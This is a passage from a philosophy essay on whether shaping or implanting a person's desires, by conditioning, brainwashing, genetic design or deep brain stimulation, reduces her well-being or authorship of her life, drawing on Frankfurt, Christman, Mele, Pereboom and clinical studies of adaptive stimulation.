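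### Worth wanting, or right for her

Perhaps the athlete's pill is bad because shuffleboard is trivial. *The Desire Machine* gives roughly this explanation. It suggests that a desire is fitting if its object is desirable, just as fear is fitting if its object is dangerous. The more fitting a desire is, the more its satisfaction contributes to a person's well-being. Suppose that the athlete's partial success in sport would count for 4 on the simple theory and complete success at shuffleboard would count for 10. If we rate the fittingness of his desire for sport at 0.8 and his desire for shuffleboard at 0.2, sport contributes 3.2 and shuffleboard only 2, so he should refuse the pill.

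Which desires are fitting may vary from one creature to another. For example, it is fitting for a dog to want dog food, but not for its owner to want it. Even so, under this proposal, a person's desires alone no longer determine what is good for her, as the paper admits.

It gives the right answer about shuffleboard but does little to protect Mara. Teaching, friendship and rest are all worth wanting, perhaps as much as writing a novel. If we weigh all her desires equally, the treatment is still the better option.

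Arneson goes further in the same direction. He holds an objective list theory, so for him the worth of what a person gets matters most. Mara's friends and job are therefore already good for her, and the treatment can't add much by making her want them more, apart from any extra enjoyment. She loses an achievement if she would have finished the novel and it would have been good, but very little if she was never going to finish it. This seems a reasonable way to assess the offer, but it leaves out whether Mara or someone else decided what she would care about.

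Connie Rosati thinks something can be worthwhile without being good for a particular person. In a 1996 article, she argues that what is good for a person must suit that person, and she connects this to our capacity for autonomy. Hypnosis, brain surgery or indoctrination might lead someone to care about things she would never otherwise have cared about. She would then match those things, but in Rosati's words, "she has been made to fit them." Rosati could therefore object to the pill even if it gave the athlete a passion for science.

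Her distinction is clearest when a person has a settled character. It is harder to apply to children, whose nature is still partly unformed and whose parents spend years making them suited to friendship and reading. It is also less clear after a person has been changed. If Mara has loved her quiet evenings for the twenty years since her surgery, it would be strange to insist that they still don't suit her.

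In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), L. W. Sumner identifies well-being with *authentic* happiness, which is a person's satisfaction with her own life when that satisfaction is informed and autonomous. A woman's happiness in her marriage isn't informed if it depends on her not knowing that her husband is deceiving her, and a person's happiness isn't autonomous if her standards for her life result from indoctrination. Mara's happiness after the treatment would be fully informed, so Sumner's verdict would depend on whether freely deciding to change her standards makes the new ones autonomous.

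The three views have different implications when someone implants a desire for something worthwhile. Suppose that Leo has never had any interest in company, and a doctor treating him for something else secretly gives him a desire for it. He joins a choir, discovers that he likes some of the singers and not others, and ten years later has four close friends. Arneson can say that Leo is better off, since friendship is good for people. Rosati would ask whether friendship suits Leo or the doctor has changed him to suit it. Sumner's account, taken strictly, implies that Leo's happiness contributes nothing to his well-being if it is not autonomous.

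That last conclusion is hard to accept. The doctor started Leo's interest in people, but Leo chose his friends and kept the friendships going, so much of the life that followed is his own doing. It matters that Leo could have changed his mind. If he could have found the choir tedious and gone home for good, his staying is some evidence of how much he valued singing and company. If the doctor had made the wish so strong that no experience could weaken it, Leo would have stayed whatever the choir was like.

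So giving a person a worthwhile desire that he can test and drop may not make his life worse. The doctor certainly wronged Leo by doing this secretly. He also made a choice that Leo might have made himself. If company and solitude are among the goods that have no correct ranking, Leo's good did not require the doctor to choose company for him, and the doctor settled what kind of person Leo would start to become. Leo lost some authorship of his life, but only a little if he decided most of what came afterwards.

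### Happy Deltas

People who object to tuning often mention Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932). In the novel, a world state grows people in bottles, sorts them into castes and conditions them to like the work and pleasures it has planned for them. Nurses show books and flowers to infants of the Delta caste, then frighten them with sirens and electric shocks until they scream at the sight of either. Recorded voices tell sleeping children how lucky they are to belong to their own caste. Adults have casual sex, sensational films and a drug called soma. Mustapha Mond, one of the rulers, says that people are happy because "they get what they want, and they never want what they can't get." A simple desire theory implies that such people's lives go almost as well as they could.

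The example appalls most readers, but they could be reacting to several things in it. The state's overriding aim is stability, so it is not benevolent in the sense used here. Its technicians also starve lower-caste embryos of oxygen, which damages their minds before anyone conditions their desires. Even without these features, the citizens' desires would be both shallow and chosen by other people.

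We can separate these two faults by changing the story. Imagine a free society in which nobody conditions anyone. Its members know about Shakespeare, physics and close friendship, and they choose soma and the films anyway. Arneson would think their lives lacked much the same goods as those of Huxley's citizens. These lives are of their own making, yet many readers would still find them depressing. So a good deal of the horror we feel at the novel must be a response to what its citizens want, not to the control over them.

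A kinder world state could condition every child to love Shakespeare, physics and close friends, and make them all able to enjoy these things. Its citizens would argue about *King Lear* and make discoveries. Their lives would seem far better than those in the novel, and probably better than many real ones. If something is still missing, it is presumably because the planners decided in advance what everyone would care about. The loss would be larger if the conditioning were so thorough that no citizen could ever come to prefer something else, such as gardening.

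Ordinary upbringing also gives people desires they did not choose. John, the outsider in Huxley's novel, loves Shakespeare because he happened to be given an old volume of the plays as a boy on a reservation. He did not choose to love Shakespeare any more than the children of the kinder state did. But nobody designed him to, and he could compare the plays with other things he had seen and been taught. If design matters in itself, it may be because of the planners' relationship to the people they design, as with the kindly master. Design can matter for its effect on people's lives only if it narrows what they can later question or reject.

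By that measure, the nurses who teach Deltas to fear books and flowers do more harm than the recordings that praise each caste. A Delta who has learned to scream at books can't find out whether he would have liked reading, and he won't feel that he is missing anything. Mara's treatment would also close off something worthwhile and remove her regret at losing it. But she has spent nine years finding out what writing is like and can consider that before she decides.

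## When a desire counts as one's own

If surgeons gave Mara a stronger love of quiet evenings, satisfying it might benefit her less because the desire was not really her own. To judge that, we need a test of when a desire is someone's own. Philosophers have looked at how the desire fits with her other attitudes, how she came to have it, and whether it responds to reasons.

Noggle (1995), in *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire*, describes Hansel, who is too easily distracted at work. He wants to want to work, but wishing for the motivation doesn't produce it. So he arranges to be conditioned: a co-worker gives him a cookie whenever he works hard. After three months the cookies stop, but the motivation stays. Most people would say the new desire is Hansel's own.

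Suppose Hansel has an equally distractible colleague, Otto. Their manager secretly arranges for cookies to appear on Otto's desk after every hour of diligent work, until Otto also wants to work. The two men's desires are equally strong and lead to the same behaviour. If Hansel's desire is his own but Otto's isn't, we should be able to explain why.

### Wanting to want

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt points out that people have desires about their desires. A *second-order volition* is a wish to be moved to act by a particular desire. Frankfurt calls someone without such wishes a *wanton*, because he does not care which of his desires he acts on. An unwilling addict craves a drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he has disowned. A willing addict is content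 with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded.

On Frankfurt's *structural* account, whether a desire is a person's own depends only on how the person's attitudes fit together at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* compares such structural features to weight and shape, which an object has regardless of how it acquired them.

Hansel meets Frankfurt's condition, since he wants to be moved by his desire to work. Otto meets it too, if he already wished he were keener. One way to separate them is to ask whether the wish produced the desire. Scanlon explains that, for Frankfurt, even the willing addict lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that he acts on the desire he wants to act on. Stump, in *Sanctification and Frankfurt on Free Will* (1988), states explicitly that a person must have her first-order volitions *because of* her second-order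 ones. Hansel meets this requirement, since he wants to work because he wanted to have that desire, but Otto does not, since his wish to be keener had no influence on the manager.

But a controller could create the higher-order desire first. In another of Noggle's examples, a psychologist conditions Gretel to want to come back to his lab and have more desires implanted. When she returns and consents, her new desires result from her own wish to have them, although the psychologist chose both the wish and the desires. The manager could similarly make Otto wish he were keener, then let him arrange the cookies himself.

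Frankfurt later required people to be *wholehearted* about the desire they act on, meaning roughly that they actively side with it, without reservation. A thorough controller could produce wholeheartedness too.

Harmony between levels of desire can also come from changing either the desires a person acts on or her attitude to them. *It's Easy Being Free* considers someone who, with enough therapy, could bring the desires she acts on into line with the ones she wants to act on. A controller could instead change her view of the desires she already acts on. With Jane, the reluctant addict, he could remove her craving or make her stop minding it. On a purely structural account, either change would bring her levels of desire into harmony.

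Aylsworth's *Autonomy and Manipulation* discusses another suggestion, from the philosopher Roger Crisp. Most people have a strong second-order desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge, so a manipulated desire will always conflict with something they want. This is a good argument against advertising, which was Crisp's target, but it helps less against someone who can also remove the desire not to be manipulated.

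Frankfurt accepts that, on his view, if a manipulator gives someone a new character, she is morally responsible for the choices it leads her to make. Circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and he thinks it does not matter whether they are natural forces or other people's designs. In a later lecture, Frankfurt (2005) says that people who take themselves seriously do not accept themselves just as they come. They need to direct themselves, "or at any rate to believe" that they do. But a controller could make them believe this while directing them himself.

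Frankfurt's account explains what is wrong with Jane's life, in which she is at odds with her own behaviour. But a person can be at peace with her desires even if she had no part in forming them.

### Learning how a desire arose

John Christman's "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991) adds a condition about how a desire developed, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993). A desire is autonomous only if the person did not resist its development when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and uninhibited, so a hypnotist can't satisfy this condition by hypnotising her into not minding how the desire developed.

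Hansel's desire easily counts as his own. Otto's desire to work counts as his own if he would have laughed about the cookies and asked for a better brand, even though nobody consulted him, but not if he would have been furious.

Aylsworth welcomes this result. He cites Andrew Sneddon's example of a benevolent neuroscientist who helps someone act on her commitment to drinking more tea. He thinks such manipulation may even enhance a person's autonomy, provided that she would accept both the method and the aim. Christman's condition therefore permits a good deal of secret manipulation, as long as the controller chooses people who would have agreed to it. The condition may well predict which desires people will be content to keep once they learn the truth. But the good-humoured Otto, like a diner whose host always orders what he would have picked, made none of the decisions, even though his attitudes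 make the manager's plan acceptable to him.

Christman noticed a different problem, which arises when someone loves being able to play the piano but hates the way she learned. If she would have resisted her teacher's methods, her love of playing seems to fail the test, however long she has had it. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he asks instead whether a person who reflected on the history of a trait would feel alienated from it and so be unable to fit it into an acceptable story of her life. The pianist can pass this test even though she hates how she learned.

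The hardest case for Christman comes from Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours every day and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth, her equally talented colleague, has thought carefully for years about how to live and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann but can't persuade her. So he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now works as Ann does, and when she reflects on her new life, she wholeheartedly approves of it.

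On Frankfurt's account, nothing is wrong with Beth's desires, while on Christman's, the answer depends on when we ask her. Before the brainwashing, she would have resisted it. Afterwards she may be delighted, since by Ann's standards the dean has rescued her from wasting her talent. She can fit this into a perfectly good story of her life. But her approval comes from the values whose origin is in question, so it is poor evidence that they are hers. Christman might say that the brainwashing has distorted her reflection. But she now reasons as well as Ann does, and calling her new starting points a distortion assumes that they aren't her own.

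Some readers think the woman who wakes up with Ann's values isn't Beth. If they're right, the dean has ended Beth's life rather than just changed it. Mele thinks the woman can still be Beth, and someone with all of Beth's memories would probably think so too.

His own explanation is that the brainwashers *bypassed* Beth's capacities for control over her mental life. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* lists among these the capacities to critically assess, endorse and sustain one's values. Beth had used these capacities to form her old values, but the brainwashers gave her new ones without engaging them.

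A bypassing account identifies a real difference between Beth and Ann, but Hansel's case complicates it. Conditioning with cookies also bypasses his assessment of reasons, because it works without persuading him of anything. His case differs because he assessed his reasons beforehand and chose the conditioning himself. The account must therefore cover the whole process, including the decision to begin it.

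Mikhail Valdman thinks that a desire's origins don't affect whether it is autonomous. On his view, a desire is autonomous if and only if the person has made it her own by deciding, after deliberation, that it is worth keeping and acting on. *Autonomy and History* objects that this is too demanding. Many people love their brothers without having deliberated about whether to continue. Valdman's condition is also too easy for Beth to meet. She could deliberate on the first morning and decide, by Ann's standards, that her new love of long hours is worth keeping.

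### Answering to reasons

On Noggle's test, which does not depend on consent, a desire is *alien* if it comes from a *quasi-belief* that contradicts something the person believes. He thinks conditioning can produce quasi-beliefs, which combine with desires to produce new desires, as beliefs do, but which a person can't discover by introspection or change by reasoning. A week after cutting himself while opening a box, he found himself drawing his hand back from a knife, although he was sure he could use it safely. In another example, a kidnapper conditions Jack to feel an urge to bark at anyone wearing a necktie. Jack does not believe that barking at ties prevents pain, but he has a quasi-belief that it does.

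On this account, whether Hansel's desire to work is authentic depends on what he learned from the cookies. Suppose he was famished at work and had nothing else to eat. He now has a quasi-belief that hard work satisfies hunger. If he believes that this is false, his desire to work is alien, even though he planned the whole thing. Suppose instead that he was well fed, and that each cookie gave him a warm feeling of accomplishment. He then has a quasi-belief that hard work promotes self-esteem. Because he also believes this, his desire is authentic.

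The same goes for Otto. On Noggle's account, it makes no difference who arranged the cookies. Noggle accepts that forced conditioning may wrong someone without giving them an alien desire. This usefully separates whether the person was wronged from whether the desire is their own, but a thorough controller can then satisfy the account easily, just by making sure that the person's beliefs match the desire, as Beth's presumably do.

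Other philosophers require a person to be able to recognise what actually matters, not only to be consistent. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, contrasts *formal* accounts, which look only at structure or procedure, with accounts that require a capacity to recognise and respond to genuine reasons. Susan Wolf's well-known example of JoJo supports the second kind. JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, grows up at his father's side, admires him and comes to share his values. As an adult he has people tortured on a whim and wholeheartedly approves of doing so. Wolf denies that he is responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to see what is wrong with his behaviour.

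Knutzen adds that formal accounts distinguish arbitrarily between facts and values. If being badly misinformed can make a choice less autonomous, it is hard to see why being blind to what matters could not. A reasons-based account also need not prescribe what people choose, since someone who can see the reasons against a choice can still make it autonomously.

A reasons-based account gives a good controller a more constructive role than the other accounts considered so far, because he might improve a person's grasp of reasons. Suppose Otto has never noticed that his colleagues stay late to finish his work. A treatment that made him more attentive to other people would let him notice, and he might then want to do his share. On this account, that desire could be more his own than his earlier idleness was.

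The cookies would give Otto the same desire but leave him as inattentive as before. Suppose his reasons for working hard changed because the firm began cheating its customers. The attentive Otto could see that hard work was now doing harm and might lose his enthusiasm, while the conditioned Otto might go on wanting to work just as much.

The dean used brainwashing to reverse Beth's choice between two good ways of life. Her ability to respond to reasons doesn't explain what she lost. A life devoted to philosophy and a more varied life are both worth living, and there may be no correct ranking of the two, so she may respond to reasons equally well before and after the brainwashing.

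So a person can live by a desire without inner conflict and with a clear view of reasons, even though she played no part in forming it. Beth may run her life well from the first morning, but she is still much less the author of her character than she was, because someone else decided what she would care about.

### Nobody chooses a first self

However, Beth's old values had a history too. She had refined them by careful thought, but she judged them by standards she already had, and those depended on earlier ones. Her earliest standards, as a small child, came from her genes, her parents and luck. Galen Strawson argued in 1994 that this makes ultimate moral responsibility impossible. To be ultimately responsible for how you are, you would have to have chosen to be that way and be responsible for the principles you used in choosing. You would then have to have chosen those principles too, using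 earlier principles, and so on without end. If a desire isn't our own when we can trace it to something we didn't choose, then none of our desires are our own.

Derk Pereboom's *four-case argument* leads from manipulation to ordinary life by small steps. It assumes *determinism*, on which the past and the laws of nature allow only one possible future. *Compatibilists* think that people could still be morally responsible for what they did in such a world, while *incompatibilists* deny it. In each case, Professor Plum kills someone called White for selfish reasons:

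1. Neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum's reasoning strongly egoistic just before he thinks about what to do. He would not have killed White otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life to reason egoistically. He then lives what seems to be a normal life until he kills White.
3. Nobody tampers with Plum's brain, but his community indoctrinates him from childhood, with the same result.
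4. Plum grows up normally in a deterministic world and comes to have the same tendencies without any manipulators.

In every case, Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions, such as approving of the desire he acts on and being able to respond to reasons. Most people think he isn't responsible in the first case. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either. He thinks the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determined what Plum did each time.

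Manipulators can have good aims. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, describe another of Mele's characters, Chuck, who enjoys killing people and deliberately made himself wholehearted about cruelty. Manipulators secretly give him the values of Sally, one of the kindest people on earth, and he then does various charitable deeds. De Marco and Cyr expect many people to think he deserves no credit for them.

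Michael McKenna runs Pereboom's argument backwards. He starts with the fourth case and says that an open-minded inquirer doesn't yet know whether an ordinary person in a deterministic world is responsible, so she should suspend judgement. If there is no relevant difference between one case and the next, she should also suspend judgement about the Plum whose brain the neuroscientists control. McKenna supports this with real examples of radical change, such as those that some new parents and religious converts report. They neither foresaw nor controlled the change, but people usually treat their new concerns as their own.

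We can ask the same question about authorship. If we reason in Pereboom's direction, ordinary lives seem to lack authorship just as manipulated ones do. If we instead start by granting that ordinary people are part authors of their lives, manipulated people may be part authors too. Neither conclusion supports an objection to Mara's surgeons, because she either has no authorship to lose or may not be losing any. Anyone who thinks that control as such makes a life less one's own has to find a difference somewhere in the series.

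### Looking for a difference

One obvious difference is that the first cases involve a manipulator. To test whether this matters, De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who is as kind as Sally until an electromagnetic storm alters her brain overnight. She wakes up, thinks it over and kills her neighbour. If Natalie isn't responsible for the killing, then the absence of a manipulator isn't enough to make someone responsible.

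A bypassing account can explain Natalie's case, since the storm bypassed her capacities just as a team of psychologists might have. Xiaofei Liu argues that cases like hers nevertheless favour accounts based on the manipulator. De Marco replies in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* that such cases give bypassing theorists no reason to switch to those accounts.

The idea of bypassing is harder to apply when someone is designed before he exists, because he has no capacities yet to bypass. In Mele's example, the goddess Diana creates a zygote that will become a man called Ernie. She knows everything about the state of her deterministic universe and its laws, so she knows that Ernie will perform a certain action thirty years later, and she creates him for that reason. She never interferes with him again, and his capacities develop and work like anyone else's.

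Some proposals deal with only part of the series. Buckareff (2025) argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that Plum is not really acting at all in the first case, because he is directly manipulated. Michael Bratman emphasises the plans and policies that connect a person's present with her past and future. On his view, manipulation undermines her agency if it breaks those connections, as it does with Beth. But a program written at Plum's birth could include a lifetime of connected plans.

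In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Sripada investigated experimentally why people judge that manipulation makes someone unfree. Their judgements depended on whether they thought the manipulation had damaged the victim's psychological capacities, not on whether they thought he lacked ultimate control. If that is right, we shouldn't assume that a verdict about brainwashing also applies to someone with an ordinary upbringing and undamaged capacities.

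McKenna suggests that a manipulated person may be just as responsible as anyone else for what she does next, but responsible for *fewer things*, because people who haven't been manipulated can also be responsible for the characters they act from. This idea works better for authorship than the search for a single dividing line. Authorship comes in degrees, so an unchosen beginning need not rule it out. Ann didn't choose the temperament she was born with, but her judgements have since helped to make her the person she is, and this would be true even if they all had causes. Beth's judgements helped to form her old values but not her new ones.

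On this approach, it matters whether the controller keeps interfering. In an earlier version of the first case, the neuroscientists produce Plum's decisions from moment to moment. If he were about to learn something that would make him less selfish, they could cancel the effect. In the fourth case, nobody could do that. The second case depends on what the program does. If it gives Plum selfish tendencies and then leaves him to learn from experience, he may be about as much the author of his life as a naturally selfish person is.

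Pereboom can reply that in a deterministic world, the past also determined what Plum would learn. That is a good reason to deny that Plum has ultimate control over himself. But a person's judgement can affect how her life goes even if she lacks ultimate control over how she judges.

### Design before birth

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas claims that design before birth reduces a person's authorship of their life. He worries about parents choosing genes to give their children particular talents or dispositions. He thinks people designed this way might be unable to see themselves as the undivided authors of their own lives.

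Habermas's argument depends on a contrast between genetic programming and upbringing. As a child grows up, she can reject the hopes her parents expressed for her or look back critically at how they raised her. But she can't argue with a genetic program, because her parents chose it before she could discuss it with them. Habermas also thinks that to feel that our actions are our own, we need to experience our bodies as having grown, not as having been made by another person. He makes an exception for preventing serious diseases, because we can presume that the future person would agree.

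One reply is that ordinary parents also settle a great deal for a child before she can object. They decide her first language and whether anyone reads to her, and she can't undo the effects by arguing with them at sixteen. But a girl whose parents chose genes for musical talent can still refuse to play the piano. Michael Sandel, who has other reasons for opposing the design of children, points out in *The Case against Perfection* (2007) that children don't choose their genes even when their parents leave those genes to chance.

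Habermas can answer that nobody plans the talents a child gets by chance, so she has no co-author. As with the planners of the kinder world state, this seems mainly a point about her relationship with her parents, unless their choice also narrows what she can later question or reject. She might feel like somebody's project, and this could harm her. But how designed people would feel is an empirical question, and the children of very ambitious parents sometimes feel the same way without genetic engineering.

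### Control that frustrates no desire

The psychologist B. F. Skinner, who studied how rewards shape behaviour, described a more continuous kind of control in his novel *Walden Two* (1948). Frazier, the founder of a rural community of about a thousand people, shows visitors how its planners use conditioning instead of force. In one exercise, children who come in tired and hungry from a long walk have to stand in front of bowls of soup for five minutes before eating. They grow up patient and cheerful. As adults they do what they want, and the planners have made sure they want what the community can provide. Frazier therefore considers them free.

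The philosopher Robert Kane calls this *covert non-constraining control*. As De Marco and Cyr explain it, the controlled person does what she wants and intends, but a controller has arranged for her to want and intend only what he has planned. A robber's threat is constraining because it frustrates his victim's desires, and the victim resents it. In Walden Two nobody feels frustrated, so nobody has that reason to object. The control isn't completely hidden, since Frazier explains his methods to visitors at length, but the members don't experience it as control.

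Kane thinks they have a superficial freedom to do what they want but lack the deeper freedom of being the ultimate source of their own purposes. He believes people can have that only if they form their characters partly through choices that nothing determined in advance. But adding such choices doesn't obviously get rid of a controller. De Marco and Cyr describe Paru, a kind woman whose manipulators give her murderous values, as they did with Sally. The laws of nature leave it open whether she will kill one neighbour, kill his twin or simply faint. She kills the first, but still doesn't seem responsible. A planner could similarly condition people to like six occupations and leave the choice among them undetermined.

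A more practical test for Walden Two is what would happen if a member grew discontented. If the planners treated her discontent as a fault in the conditioning and removed it, no member could use her own judgement to change her life in ways the planners had not approved. But if they used the soup exercise to teach children patience and then left them alone, the exercise might give the children more control over their lives as adults, because patience is useful for many purposes, including leaving Walden Two.

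### From responsibility to the value of a life

Most of these examples come from debates about moral responsibility. Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* concerns "basic desert" responsibility, which means, roughly, deserving praise or blame simply for what one has done, rather than because praising or blaming would do any good. We can't assume that whatever removes this kind of responsibility also makes a life worse. Pereboom denies that anyone has it, but *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* describes his position as optimistic scepticism, because he thinks that life without it can still be meaningful.

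Philosophers also disagree about how responsibility relates to autonomy. Knutzen argues that an autonomous person is responsible for her choices, and that more autonomy normally brings more responsibility. John Martin Fischer thinks that our intuitions about manipulated people reflect their lack of autonomy, and that a person can be responsible without being autonomous. If Fischer is right, we may learn more from the examples about authorship than about blame. Even then, they would show only that control had reduced a person's autonomy. To conclude that her life was worse for her, we would need a further premise, such as that, other things being equal, a life is better for a person the more her own judgement has shaped the desires she lives by.

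One theory of well-being comes close to supplying it. In *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, Raibley (2013) describes the view that it is directly good for people to realise their values knowingly and through their own activity. A *value* here is something a person cares about for its own sake, and she sees caring about it as part of who she is and wants to be. This view would count against Mara's machine, since she would not really realise anything in it. Raibley also thinks the view leaves no easy shortcut to well-being, because people find it harder to change what they deeply care about than to pick up easily satisfied desires. But the dean's brainwashers have managed to change what Beth deeply cares about. She now identifies with Ann's values and realises them every day through her own hard work, so on this view her life may be going as well as Ann's.

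We can say that Beth is worse off only if we add that the origin of her values affects how much she benefits from realising them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples of things whose classification depends on their history. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, and a dollar bill is genuine only if the government produced it by the proper means. These examples suggest different answers about Beth. A burn from a lamp hurts as much as a sunburn, which suggests that she could benefit just as much whatever the origin of her values. But even a perfect counterfeit bill is not worth a dollar, which suggests that their origin could affect how much she benefits.

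Beth's new life seems more like the burn. Her articles are as good as Ann's, and she enjoys writing them as much, so it is hard to believe that what the dean did stops these things from being good for her. But if Hurka is right that it is good to choose for oneself which of several lives to lead, Beth lost that good when the dean overturned her choice. This is a reason to think that the brainwashing made her life worse in one respect, but it doesn't show that her life is worse overall.

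## Drugs and brain stimulation as the means of change

Beth's dean called in the brainwashers only after he failed to persuade her. If he had argued better, she might have come to love long hours anyway, and few people would say that he had taken anything from her. Brainwashing acts directly on the brain, but that may not be why he was wrong to use it. Lessons and arguments change people's brains too, since someone who has learned French must differ physically from someone who hasn't. And many people take drugs that lift their mood without feeling that someone else controls their lives.

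### Direct and indirect means

In "Moral Enhancement: Do Means Matter Morally?" (2015), Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer examine the difference between direct and indirect attempts to make people behave better. What they say also applies to other changes of character. *Direct* interventions, such as drugs and electrical stimulation, act on the brain itself. *Indirect* ones, such as education and talking therapy, act through what a person perceives and thinks.

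Focquaert and Schermer conclude that this difference matters only because it usually accompanies another, between active and passive interventions. An *active* intervention works only if the person takes part in it, while a *passive* one works whatever she does. Someone who sees a therapist about her temper has to notice when she is angry and try other ways of responding. She may discover that some of her anger was justified and decide to keep it. If a pill had the same effect on her temper, she would only have to swallow it. Focquaert and Schermer think passive interventions can be acceptable with safeguards but are more likely than active ones to compromise a person's autonomy and disrupt her identity.

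Methods that act directly on the brain are not always the ones that leave a person passive. Recordings influence the sleeping children in Huxley's *Brave New World* indirectly, through their ears, but the children contribute nothing. Researchers have tested drugs meant to help anxious patients learn more from therapy. These drugs act directly on the brain, but the patients still have to do the therapy.

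Neil Levy denies that the brain is ethically special. The strong version of his *parity principle*, in *Neuroethics* (2007), relies on the idea that notebooks and other aids can literally be part of a person's mind. The weaker version, which does not depend on that idea, holds that, other things being equal, changing the external things we think with is on a par with changing our brains, to the extent that our reasons for worrying about one also apply to the other. If a man with a failing memory relies on a notebook, someone who secretly rewrites it may harm him as much as someone who tampers with his memories. Anyone who objects to a pill must therefore say what is bad about it, and then check whether some lessons and advertisements have the same fault.

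Levy's principle is hard to reject, mainly because it is qualified by "other things being equal". Focquaert and Schermer can accept it and reply that other things seldom are equal. If the dean had needed Beth's cooperation at every step, she could have stopped him at any of them. On both views, we should look less at the brain and more at how much control the person has before, during and after the change. Deep brain stimulation is a good case because it is about as direct as an intervention can be and doctors already use it.

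### Who sets the current

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes in a chosen area of the brain and connect them to a stimulator in the chest, which sends a low current. *Losing Meaning* explains that a remote control can turn the device on and off and adjust its settings. Doctors mostly use it for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders. In *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, a Dutch article on the ethics of using it in psychiatry, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) name severe obsessive-compulsive disorder as the only psychiatric condition for which it was then a recognised treatment.

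Deep brain stimulation can help a great deal with Parkinson's. HealthDay's *Subthalamic deep brain stimulation effective long term for Parkinson disease* (2025) reports on 137 of the original 191 patients, who completed five years of follow-up. On a scale of movement problems where lower is better, their average score without medication fell from 42.8 to 21.1 after one year and was 27.6 after five. We don't know how the other 54 would have scored.

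Patients have less control over deep brain stimulation than over drugs or therapy, according to Leentjens and colleagues. A patient can stop taking medication against her doctor's advice or ignore what a therapist says, but a patient with a stimulator depends largely on the doctor for its settings. *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder* notes that a smile, mirth or a change of mood during adjustment might help doctors choose which contacts on the electrode to use, although nobody yet knows how well these reactions predict the patient's progress.

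Patients do not always govern themselves better when they control the stimulation. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, retells a case published in 1986. To relieve her chronic pain, an American woman had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and a device to stimulate it herself. She found the sensation erotic, turned the current up almost to full power and spent whole days pressing the button. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected to wash and developed an open sore on the finger she used. Although she set the current herself, her life during those two years was very little of her own making.

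A newer kind of stimulator adjusts its own current in response to a signal in the patient's brain. This is called *adaptive* stimulation, whereas ordinary stimulation is continuous and stays the same until someone changes it. *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* describes how adaptive stimulation works for Parkinson's, the only condition for which American regulators have approved it. Electrical activity at 13 to 35 cycles per second, called beta activity, accompanies slowness and rigidity, and subsides when medication or stimulation is working. The device measures this activity through the electrodes and adjusts the current accordingly. Some devices compare the activity with a single threshold, while others are designed to keep it between an upper and a lower one.

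The early results were striking, but they came from very few people. *The somato-cognitive action network in parkinsonian gait dysfunction and closed-loop neuromodulation* describes an experiment by Little and colleagues on eight patients whose electrode wires were still outside the body. Arm movement scores improved by 49.7 per cent with adaptive stimulation and 30.5 per cent with continuous stimulation, although the adaptive current was on for about 56 per cent less time. A review, *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies, each with fewer than 15 patients, which found an advantage of about 34 per cent for adaptive stimulation in movement symptoms. Other studies have found the two methods equally good, and *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports equivalent results for patients who had impaired walking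 or froze as they walked.

The main evidence about longer use at home comes from ADAPT-PD, an international trial published as *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025). It enrolled 68 people already stable on continuous stimulation. Of these, 45 tried adaptive stimulation and 44 entered the long-term follow-up, though the figures in the review are lower for the later stages. The trial suggests that adaptive stimulation preserves the benefits people already had. According to *Smart brain stimulation shows promise for Parkinson's patients*, 40 participants chose to keep it when the follow-up ended. In a smaller study, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, eight patients spent two weeks on each method. As a group, they had better overall well-being on adaptive stimulation, but the improvement was clear for only three of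 them. Six of the eight chose to stay on it.

These preferences are weaker evidence than they look. ADAPT-PD did not randomly assign people to adaptive or continuous stimulation, and patients in the smaller study knew which kind they were getting, so some may have preferred the adaptive kind because it was new. Still, they seem unlikely to have given up much authorship of their lives. The device helps a Parkinson's patient do something she wants to do, such as pick up a cup, and few people want to decide from minute to minute how much current that takes.

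Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, discusses Cora, a fictional patient with depression whose brain stimulator regulates her mood by responding automatically to her brain activity. When Cora goes to a funeral, she ought to feel sad. But the device measures only neural activity and can't detect that she is at a funeral, so it may treat her grief as a symptom. Cora could approve each adjustment, but Richter doubts this would be practical several times a day.

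Richter proposes that patients may delegate the choice of means, and even of some ends, to a device if this preserves or increases their autonomy and if they can understand, challenge and interrupt what it does. The Parkinson's device easily meets the first condition, but Cora's meets it less well. Like the operator who set Mara's mood every morning, Cora's device might keep her from noticing that she was unhappy with her job, and then she would have no reason to interrupt it.

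### A choice between two wards

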